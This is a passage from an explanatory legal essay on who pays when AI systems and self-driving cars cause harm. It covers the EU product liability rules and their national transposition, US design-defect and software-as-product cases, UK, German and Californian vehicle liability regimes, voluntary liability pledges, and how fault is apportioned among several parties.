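None of this applies if the driver alone caused the crash. If the lane-keeping system had handed back control in good time with a clear warning, and the driver had ignored it, the carmaker would have a strong argument that the system was not defective.

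### Progress in the member states

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as having finished, and Reed Smith adds Lithuania. Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that parliament passed the law, which applies from 9 December.

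In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had only drafts or bills. Reed Smith's survey in late summer found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The directive does not apply directly, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline will have to use the old national law for now. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to cover the delay.

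National laws may not be stricter or looser than the directive except where it allows this. Covington, a law firm, and Reed Smith describe several differences, some of them in drafts that may still change:

- Finland's draft has no development-risk defence. Germany keeps the defence but excludes products of genetic engineering.
- Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in Article 10.
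- Danish courts could order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finnish courts could only control how a company presents evidence it already has, and could not fine it for refusing.
- Denmark would make distributors liable for damage unless they prove that there was no negligence.

Finland's choice matters most for a patient harmed by an undiscoverable defect, who could recover damages there but not in Germany. The Finnish and Swedish thresholds may not survive, because the directive does not expressly permit states to change its wording on this point.

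### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the new product liability rules. The proposal dealt with claims based on fault. It could have covered deployers as well as developers, and lost jobs or discrimination as well as injuries. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Wolf Theiss now describes the product directive as the EU's principal no-fault framework for harm from AI.

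The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of information about high-risk systems, in some cases before a victim had sued. If a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, as long as that was reasonably likely. The proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable.

Suppose an employer feeds its hiring filter outdated applicant records, against the developer's instructions, and the filter ranks a qualified woman near the bottom. Under the proposal, she could have sought the filter's logs and, after proving the misuse, might have asked a court to presume that the misuse had lowered her ranking. She would still have had to show that she missed out on the job because of the ranking and that national law provided compensation for such a loss. Without the proposal, she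 also has to prove that the misuse lowered her ranking, using whatever disclosure national law or the GDPR allows.

The withdrawal hurt patients injured by a defective scan reader much less, because the product directive gives them similar help in claims against the developer. That help does not cover a claim that the hospital used a sound program carelessly. The withdrawal therefore mainly hurt people with claims against deployers and people whose losses involve no injury, property damage or lost data.

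### Design defects in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the risks of a design against its benefits, and many states require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product safer.

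Neither test perfectly suits a program that reads scans. Few patients have any expectation of how often a stroke program should miss a stroke at the back of the brain, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the consumer-expectations test applies only where everyday experience can support a conclusion about a design's safety. The risk-utility test requires technical evidence. The patient's expert might propose a lower threshold for flagging scans, but the developer would reply that this would cause more false alarms. An expert who proposes different training data may have to retrain the program to show that it would have found the patient's stroke without missing others.

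The risk-utility test also brings back much of the reasoning about fault, because a design that omits a cheap and effective precaution fails the test for nearly the same reason that the omission is negligent under Hand's formula. The longer lockout proposed in *Benavides* is one such precaution. Florida law, where that crash happened, requires less of claimants, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2015 that they need not prove an alternative design.

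American courts also have to decide whether software is a product. This was not difficult in *Benavides*, because a car is plainly a product, but the status of standalone software is less certain. An influential 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute defines products as tangible property, plus other things that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way to tangible property.

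In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a woman sued the foundation behind a program that New Jersey judges used to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A man released days earlier had allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court ruled against her because the program was neither distributed commercially nor similar to tangible property. The court reasoned that the program provided information and recommendations, which are not products. The developer of a program that reads scans could also describe its output as information and recommendations, but would find it harder to deny selling the program commercially.

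The main recent ruling on the other side is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging that the app was defectively designed, partly because it did not properly check users' ages. The company argued that the app was a service and that the claims concerned ideas and expression.

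In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

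Character.AI's chatbots are far less narrow than a scan reader, but Conway's distinction would help a patient. A claim that the developer set the threshold too high, or trained the program on too few scans of the back of the brain, concerns design, while a claim that the words "no abnormality" were false seems more about information. Patients' lawyers therefore have good reason to frame their claims as design claims. Other judges need not follow Conway, though, and *Rodgers* remains a useful authority for developers.

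### The arguments over strict liability

Industry groups argue that strict liability makes useful products too risky to sell. According to an entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2026), Germany's main industry federation believes the new directive shifts the balance against manufacturers and risks abusive lawsuits, and it wants courts to read the rules narrowly. The German chambers of commerce object in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that companies will have to produce expensive documentation to protect themselves against speculative demands for evidence. Both groups represent companies that would have to pay, and neither objection shows that any company has withdrawn a product.

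A reasonable economic argument supports the worry. Suppose radiologists at a hospital miss 60 of 1,000 strokes a year, a stroke program reduces this to 30, and each miss causes a loss of €500,000. If the developer had to pay for all 30, it would owe €15 million a year, or €15,000 for each stroke patient. The hospital might refuse to pay a price that covered this, since without the program it would be liable only for careless misses. If it refused, 30 more patients a year would go home untreated than with the program.

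But the developer owes this much only if every miss counts as a defect. If courts judge the program by its record, and only five of the 30 misses result from the program's undisclosed weakness in examining the back of the brain, the developer owes €2.5 million. It could reduce that further by retraining the program or warning hospitals. How courts define a defect may therefore affect innovation more than whether liability is strict.

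Research on older industries links liability to both more and less innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies did more product research as their liability costs rose, except where those costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patents for medical implants fell sharply, relative to those for other medical technologies, after companies that supplied materials for jaw implants faced liability claims. Those suppliers earned very little from implants and could easily stop selling to implant makers. A firm that licenses a general-purpose model cheaply to developers of medical software might also stop supplying them if it faced similar claims.

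Under the directive, component makers are not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions its maker gave them. A small software supplier can also get its customer to waive the right to recover money from it, but an injured person can still sue the supplier. Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts did not include the waiver rule as a separate provision.

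The case for strict liability rests largely on how hard it is to prove fault. A patient who sues in negligence must show what a reasonable developer would have tested, what those tests would have revealed and what the developer should then have done, when most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. The old product rules did not require victims to prove carelessness, but the directive's preamble, in a Danish version published by Denmark's parliament, records that victims still had difficulty gathering evidence, particularly as technology became more complex.

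Better disclosure could solve part of this problem without strict liability, and the AI Liability Directive would have taken roughly this approach. Disclosure would help a patient if the developer had hidden bad test results, but not if the developer had tested carefully and missed a discoverable flaw that a reasonable firm could also have missed, since the documents would only confirm that the developer took care. Strict liability gives the patient a claim even in the second case. The developer can spread the cost over every hospital that buys the program, whereas the patient would bear the loss of an arm alone.

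## Rules that name the responsible party in advance

A patient who sues the developer of a defective program does not have to prove carelessness, but still has to prove the defect. Some statutes remove that requirement too, by naming a person or firm that must pay, or answer to a regulator, whenever a certain kind of harm occurs. Most examples concern self-driving cars, which may have no human supervisor.

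### Certainty for victims and the cheapest precaution

Suppose a driverless van injures a cyclist, who loses €40,000. The cause might be the maker's software, a missed update or a sensor the owner never cleaned, and experts might charge €30,000 to find out which. If the law makes the van's insurer pay, the cyclist gets the money without waiting for the answer. The insurer can then decide whether to investigate. If it is handling 20 similar claims, it has far more reason to do so than the cyclist had.

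The other reason for naming a party is economic. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a software fault in 100,000 cars causes 50 crashes a year, each costing €40,000, for a total of €2 million. The maker could fix the fault with a €500,000 update. The owners could prevent the same crashes only by paying €60 per car for inspections, a total of €6 million. A liable maker will pay for the update because it saves €1.5 million in the first year. If the owners are liable, each faces an expected loss of €20 a year and won't spend €60 to avoid it. Paying the maker €5 each for the update would be cheaper, but 100,000 strangers can rarely organise that.

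The party a victim can find most easily is not always the one that can prevent the harm most cheaply. British, German and Californian lawmakers have made different choices about which party to hold responsible.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister can authorise a car to drive itself on the roads of Great Britain. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in, so a supervised system such as Tesla's Autopilot would not qualify. Every authorised car must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", a firm with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the legal standard, and a public register must name that firm. The rules must also aim to ensure that the firm is competent and financially sound, which should exclude a shell company with no assets.

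If the car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can order the entity to prevent similar ones, fine it, or make it compensate road users for loss, damage, or "inconvenience or annoyance". The minister does not have to show that anyone at the firm was careless. These powers don't apply if the infraction happened entirely because a licensed operator broke the rules. A licensed operator is a firm that oversees journeys on which nobody in the car is ready to take over.

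The government can also require a firm to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the firm supplies. If the firm then commits an offence by withholding or falsifying safety information, the nominated person is guilty too, unless they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Nominating someone beforehand avoids part of the kind of search that followed Robodebt, when a Royal Commission had to establish which officials had known what.

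The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person is not guilty of offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk or has no licence can still be prosecuted. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the user walks away from, or a user who tampered with the car so that the feature would work outside its authorised area.

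For other purposes the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. It is also a new offence to turn the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.

A car may hand control back by issuing a transition demand. For example, if it detects motorway roadworks that it can't handle, it alerts the user and continues to drive itself for a set time, the transition period, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. If the car hits a cone during that period, the user is still immune. The immunity ends when the period does, even if the user has not touched the wheel. However, the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, perhaps by stopping. If it breaks that requirement and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity.

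These rules allow for the time people need to take over. The alert in the Tempe crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, which no regulator could accept as a transition period. The right length is less obvious. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, drivers took up to 26 seconds to take over when there was no emergency, so a ten-second period would have been too short for the slowest.

A user who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had ended. The best evidence will usually be the car's data, but the self-driving entity may hold that data and may prefer to blame the user.

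Section 47 deals with criminal liability. Compensation is covered by an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay people injured in an accident that the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault or made a defective part. The law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* treats the 2024 Act as building on this arrangement.

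No private motorist has the immunity yet, because the minister cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles is in force. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament on 17 June, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that the government was consulting on a draft. Officials would use the principles in the consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), to decide whether to allow a particular vehicle on the roads. The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full system. The rules for self-driving taxi and bus services are the first significant operational parts of the Act to take effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

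### Germany's liability of the keeper

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car's keeper is liable for any death, injury or property damage that occurs in the operation of the car. The keeper is the person who has the use of the car and pays to run it, usually the owner but sometimes someone who leases it. The rule is more than a century old, and it applies whether the keeper, another driver or the software made the mistake. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

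The law limits how much the keeper has to pay when not at fault. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the damage.

This rule would help the woman whom a lane-keeping car hit at a German bus stop. To claim €200,000 from the carmaker, she had to establish a defect, with help from disclosure and presumptions. She could claim the same amount from the keeper's insurer by proving little more than that the car hit her and what she lost. The insurer could then pursue the carmaker over the defect.

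The driver is liable as well unless he proves he was not at fault. A driver using an approved Level 3 system must stay alert enough to take over when the car asks or when the need is obvious. For cars with no driver, a 2021 law adds a technical supervisor, who can shut the car down remotely. The keeper remains liable and must insure the supervisor too.

Keepers can do very little about the software, so on Calabresi's reasoning the German rule makes the wrong party liable. Insurers can correct this by recovering money from makers or by charging more to insure cars with poor software. But if an insurer finds it cheaper to spread a €40,000 loss across its customers than to sue, the maker has no incentive to improve the software. The British compensation arrangement has the same weakness, although there the self-driving entity also faces penalties.

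### Traffic notices for driverless cars in California

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" addressed to the manufacturer instead, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In California, "manufacturer" includes a firm that fits self-driving technology to another company's car. The notice identifies the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate.

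The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, lets the manufacturer contest the allegation and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

A notice is much weaker than a traffic ticket. It carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the regulator may depend on companies to report themselves. One reason for avoiding ordinary tickets was that traffic courts' penalties are designed for individuals, as the Judicial Council of California (2024)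 warned legislators.

The DMV has told reporters that it will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit (The Washington Times, 2026). For a company with thousands of cars, these penalties are a far more serious threat than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

The power to restrict a permit is also new. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that the department could now limit a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it operates. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act. In August 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV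 withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

Naming a company also gives emergency services someone to call, but this helps only if the company answers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. According to the Assembly's paper, dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds.

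### The order against Waymo

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from all of California's freeways after two incidents. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. The department found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

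Waymo replied that the incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. Without a collision or injury, a claim for damages would fail, but a regulator that controls a permit can act before anyone gets hurt. The DMV held the company responsible for how its cars behaved and did not have to identify a careless engineer. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo should have expected by November that its cars might enter another construction zone, and this still helps to explain why the DMV was so strict. Its cars had driven into construction zones in May, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June the company recalled thousands of robotaxis to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that federal regulators had counted 13 such cases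 in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May.

An order like this doesn't compensate anyone, so a road worker injured by one of the cars would still have to bring a claim for negligence or product liability. The order may also make some passengers less safe. If Waymo's cars crash less often on freeways than human drivers do, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face a higher risk of a crash.

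### Makers that accept liability voluntarily

In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz said it would accept legal responsibility for accidents caused by a fault in Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) reports that no carmaker had made such a commitment before.

Press accounts disagree about how much liability Mercedes promised to accept. Quick's *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system* relays a report that the company would be liable for any accident the system caused, whether or not the driver was paying attention. *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* reports a narrower commitment. Mercedes would be responsible for faults in the technology but not for a driver's failure to meet their duty of care, and its responsibility would end once the driver had received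 a ten-second warning to take over.

Mercedes-Benz's American subscription terms, issued in March 2024, are closer to the narrower version. They require users to be ready to take over when the car prompts them or when "obvious circumstances" call for it. As far as the law allows, the company excludes liability for misuse, a third party's negligence, and damage that the customer's own insurance does or could cover. These limits don't apply to death or personal injury. An owner whose car hits a barrier might therefore have to claim on their own insurance for the damage to the car, but could still sue Mercedes over a broken leg.

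Such a promise gives less security than a statute. A pedestrian has no contract with Mercedes and would still need a claim that a court recognises, although the company would find it embarrassing to fight one. Mercedes can also stop selling the system, and has done so for now. WardsAuto reports that the company is moving to supervised assistance while it develops a faster Level 3 system. A spokesperson quoted by InsideEVs said Drive Pilot didn't offer customers much benefit. It is unclear whether the promise still covers cars already sold.

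Liability may have limited the system's appeal. S&P Global (2026) says Level 3 systems have low speed limits and narrow operating conditions because manufacturers assume liability while the systems are active. Calabresi would approve of that caution. But because the rule applies only when nobody has to watch the road, it also gives manufacturers a reason to sell supervised systems, which leave the driver responsible. S&P Global expects supervised systems to face fewer legal hurdles.

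Digital Diagnostics has made a similar commitment in medicine. Its test for diabetic eye disease, now called LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading them. American regulators authorised it in 2018 after a trial in which it detected the disease in about 87% of patients who had it and cleared about 91% of those who did not. The company accepts liability for the test's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, argues that family doctors who cannot read a retinal photograph should not be held responsible for the reading.

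Digital Diagnostics' commitment covers the test when a clinic uses it as approved. It does not protect a clinic that tests patients outside the approved group or ignores a positive result. The company does not appear to have withdrawn the commitment, though its contracts with clinics determine the exact terms. The commitment is easier to insure because the task is narrow. If 2,000 people with the disease take the test, the insurer can expect about 260 missed cases and estimate how many will lead to serious harm before the next screening.

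### Moral reasons to answer without being at fault

A company may accept liability because it helps sales. The philosopher Trystan Goetze offers a moral reason to accept responsibility, which he calls moral entanglement. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologises and pays for it, even if reasonable supervision would not have prevented it. The neighbour would think badly of a parent who refused because they had done nothing wrong. Goetze argues that computing professionals are similarly entangled with the autonomous systems they create.

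Goetze distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility: accepting fault, taking on obligations, and fulfilling them. The appropriate way depends on how closely the person is entangled with what happened. The developer that tested its stroke program carefully and still missed a flaw would not have to accept fault, but it might owe the patient an explanation and help.

It is hard to say where entanglement stops. The lead engineer seems closely tied to a missed stroke, but hundreds of others contributed, including the doctors who labelled the training scans and the programmer who built the login page. Goetze can answer that their entanglement is weaker, but nobody has a way to measure it. A child also has at most a few parents, whereas hundreds of employees would share this duty, and each could easily ignore it. That is a practical reason to place the duty on the firm.

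Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can close a responsibility gap just by declaring that they take responsibility, much as they can give consent by saying so. He rejects Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He defends the weaker claim that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, either before or after it happens.

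The weaker claim, that declaring someone responsible can give them a duty to explain, is easier to believe. A declaration can create this duty just as a promise does, but it can't make a careful radiologist blameworthy, because blame depends on what a person did. Lang and colleagues discuss a radiologist who deferred to a program about a malignant tumour, and they want the people involved to take on responsibility in roughly this sense.

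If taking responsibility is voluntary, the radiologist, the hospital and the developer can all decline it, which leaves the family no better off. Kiener explains how a gap can close, but we need something like Goetze's entanglement to explain why a particular person ought to close it. A hospital might also press its most junior radiologist to volunteer, which would recreate the moral crumple zone. And a person who takes on answerability for an opaque program may have no explanation to give. A statute that names the organisation solves the first two problems but not the lack of an explanation.

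### Treating AI as an employee or as a dangerous activity

For most narrow systems, unlike cars, no special statute names who must pay when they cause harm. Several legal scholars, including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, have proposed extending vicarious liability, so that a firm would be liable for its AI systems roughly as it is for its employees. Because a program cannot commit a legal wrong, courts would need a standard for judging its work.

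In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested a rule that names the responsible party in advance. A firm that uses AI in place of a human helper would be liable whenever it would have been liable for the human. Courts would judge the program by the standard for people until such programs performed better than people, and would then compare them with other available technology.

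The alternative is to treat AI as a dangerous activity. American courts impose strict liability for blasting because it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, capped at €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left this out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

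The choice of rule makes a large difference to the hospital whose program misses about 30 strokes a year. Suppose staff carelessness caused four of the misses, a competent radiologist would have caught 12, including those four, and the best rival program would have caught 20. If every missed stroke causes an injury, the hospital would have to compensate the following number of patients under each rule.

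| Rule | Patients compensated |
|---|---|
| Negligence by the hospital's own staff | 4 |
| Vicarious liability, human standard | 12 |
| Vicarious liability, best available technology | 20 |
| Strict liability for every miss | 30 |

Blasting is a poor comparison for a program that halves the number of missed strokes, since using the program makes the hospital safer. It is also a poor comparison for a hiring filter, whose victims lose wages but are not physically injured. Driverless cars are more like blasting because they can kill strangers, but it is hard to call them abnormally dangerous if they crash less often than human drivers.

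The comparison with an employee suits tasks that people used to do, such as reading scans and sorting applications. Its main problem is that programs and people make different mistakes. The stroke program may catch 30 strokes a year that radiologists would miss, and then miss one that any radiologist would have seen. Its yearly record would be good despite its failure on that scan. Courts judge a human doctor on the individual case, and the injured patient could fairly ask them to judge the program the same way. The hospital would then have to pay for that miss and get no credit for the strokes the program caught.

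The US Senate's main AI safety proposals of 2026 concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, so they would affect a narrow tool only if it ran on such a model. But the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and defines them broadly enough to include scan readers and hiring filters. Victims could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle the American dispute over whether software is a product, but a claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the system. The injured woman in Germany does not have to show this when she claims from the keeper's insurer.

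## How responsibility is divided among several parties

When a rule sets out in advance who must pay, a victim knows whom to claim from. Most narrow AI systems are not covered by such a rule, and often several parties are at fault. It can then be hard to hold any one of them responsible, as it was after the Therac-25 overdoses. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government, where many officials contribute to each decision.

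Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that AI supply chains involve many actors and complex systems, which makes it hard to prove who caused a harm. Even when everyone knows what happened, responsibility can still be hard to divide, because a serious injury can result from several lapses that each deserve only mild criticism.

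People can blame one party more without blaming another less, but a financial loss is a fixed amount. If a patient loses $100,000, another party or the patient must cover whatever one party does not pay. Courts therefore need rules of apportionment, which divide fault or damages among the parties.

Vicarious liability makes it easier to divide responsibility when one party employs another. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares. The total of 64% passed the 60% threshold in state law, so the victim could collect the whole award from the employer.

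### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose a rental company skips a safety update for its cars' lane-keeping system. A customer looks at a phone while driving and lets the car drift into a cyclist riding without lights. The cyclist's losses total $100,000. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the rental company (the deployer), 30% to the driver (the user), and 20% to the cyclist.

Two sets of rules determine what happens next, and the first concerns the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, a court subtracts the cyclist's 20% and awards $80,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Most American states have abandoned that rule, but Maryland's highest court declined to do so in 2013. Many states use a compromise that bars victims only if their share reaches 50% or 51%, so this cyclist would still receive $80,000.

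The second set determines how much the cyclist can collect from each defendant. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $80,000 from either defendant, who may then claim the other's share back. The difference matters when one defendant has no money. The table shows what the cyclist receives.

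| Rule | Both defendants can pay | The driver cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, with the driver's unpaid share divided again | $80,000 | $71,429 |
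| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

In the fourth row, the court divides the driver's unpaid $30,000 between the company and the cyclist in proportion to their fault, 50 to 20. The company pays another $21,429, and the cyclist bears the remaining $8,571. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Connecticut and Oregon among the states with a rule like this.

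Under rules with a threshold, a small difference in fault can change who bears a large sum. If the jury had put 51% on the company and 29% on the driver, the company would owe up to $80,000 under the third rule, up to $30,000 more because of one percentage point. Under contributory negligence, a victim whose share rises from 0% to 1% loses $100,000.

The argument over joint and several liability is about who should bear the risk that a defendant cannot pay. The company can object that it might have to pay almost everything even if it was only 1% at fault. Supporters reply that the company's carelessness was a cause of the whole injury, and that the cyclist did not choose to have the driver as a debtor. Dividing the unpaid share again seems fairest when the victim was also careless, because everyone at fault then bears part of the shortfall. If the victim did nothing wrong, this gives the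 same result as joint and several liability.

Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33% of the compensation in *Benavides*. The EU's new product liability directive instead makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

### What contracts between vendors and deployers can change

A developer and a hospital can agree in advance which of them will ultimately pay for an injury. They may use an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses, or a cap on how much one side can recover from the other. According to *AI Insurance Gap*, an article by the law firm Honigman, most agreements with AI vendors cap total liability, including indemnities, at 12 months of fees.

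Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for its AI stroke software. A court awards an injured patient $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full amount from the hospital. Ordinarily the hospital could then recover $600,000 from the developer. If a cap on the developer's liability limits that claim to one year's fees, the hospital recovers only $100,000 and bears $900,000, more than twice the $400,000 share the court assigned to it.

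Contracts can match liability to fault more closely. *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests keeping ordinary defects under a general liability cap, with correction as the first remedy, and setting separate or higher caps for risks such as data protection and regulatory violations. The customer would bear the consequences of flawed inputs it supplied. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of the AI contracts in one study promised that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary cloud software.

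These terms don't bind the patient, who did not agree to them. The patient can sue the developer for the full $1 million, regardless of any cap the hospital accepted. If the hospital had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer would still have to pay the patient and then ask the hospital for the money.

A contract can indirectly harm someone who did not sign it. If a clinic agreed to a low cap on the developer's liability to it, and the patient cannot recover damages from the developer, the clinic may go bankrupt before it pays the patient. The contract can also affect how fault is divided. If the clinic promised that a radiologist would read every scan, the developer can argue more convincingly that it reasonably relied on that promise.

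People who have accepted a vendor's terms are in a weaker position than outsiders. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft over false statements about him in its Bing search results, but he was also a Microsoft user. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland paused the case so that an arbitrator could hear it, as Microsoft's terms required.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* limits what such contracts can do and sets out how courts should divide fault in one kind of case. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. That start date was still in place on 20 November (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law replaces a broader Colorado AI Act of 2024 that never took effect. Legislators dropped the earlier law's duty to take care to avoid discrimination by algorithms (Dupree and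 Bates, 2026, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It would cover a hiring filter that ranks applicants, but not a spreadsheet that a person has to analyse. The law creates no new right to sue, but if someone brings a claim under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, both the developer and the deployer may be liable, and the court must allocate fault between them according to their "relative fault for the violation".

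Under this section of the Colorado law, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose a firm sells a program for scheduling interviews, and an employer uses its records of applicants' availability to reject people with caring duties. The employer would be liable for any resulting discrimination, and the developer normally would not. If the firm had advertised the program as a way to screen applicants, it could be liable too. A claimant in Colorado will be able to rely on the text of the law, whereas Derek Mobley had to persuade a judge that Workday was an agent of its customers before his claims could proceed.

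The law also voids any contract term that indemnifies a developer or deployer against damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. If a court put 60% of a $100,000 award on the developer, the developer could not use such a term to pass its $60,000 share to the employer, but it could still claim on its insurance. The rule does not apply to a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the product in an unintended way. A cap on the developer's liability may be harder to classify, because the law also voids terms that merely have the effect of an indemnity.

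Some discrimination claims require no proof of intent or carelessness, so it is unclear what a court should compare when it measures "relative fault". It might consider who chose the filter's criteria and who could have tested the results. The law also creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, so if the developer has gone bankrupt, the rejected applicant could lose the developer's 60% share. The applicant could reply that the employer owes the full amount for its own hiring decision, since the law preserves separate liability under other state law. Courts will have to decide how these provisions interact.

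### Mock jurors who blame the AI system

In an American trial, a jury often decides what percentage of the responsibility each party bears, based on its conduct. The jurors in the radiology experiments decided only whether a doctor should be liable. In an experiment reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans for the percentages. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were better educated than most juries.

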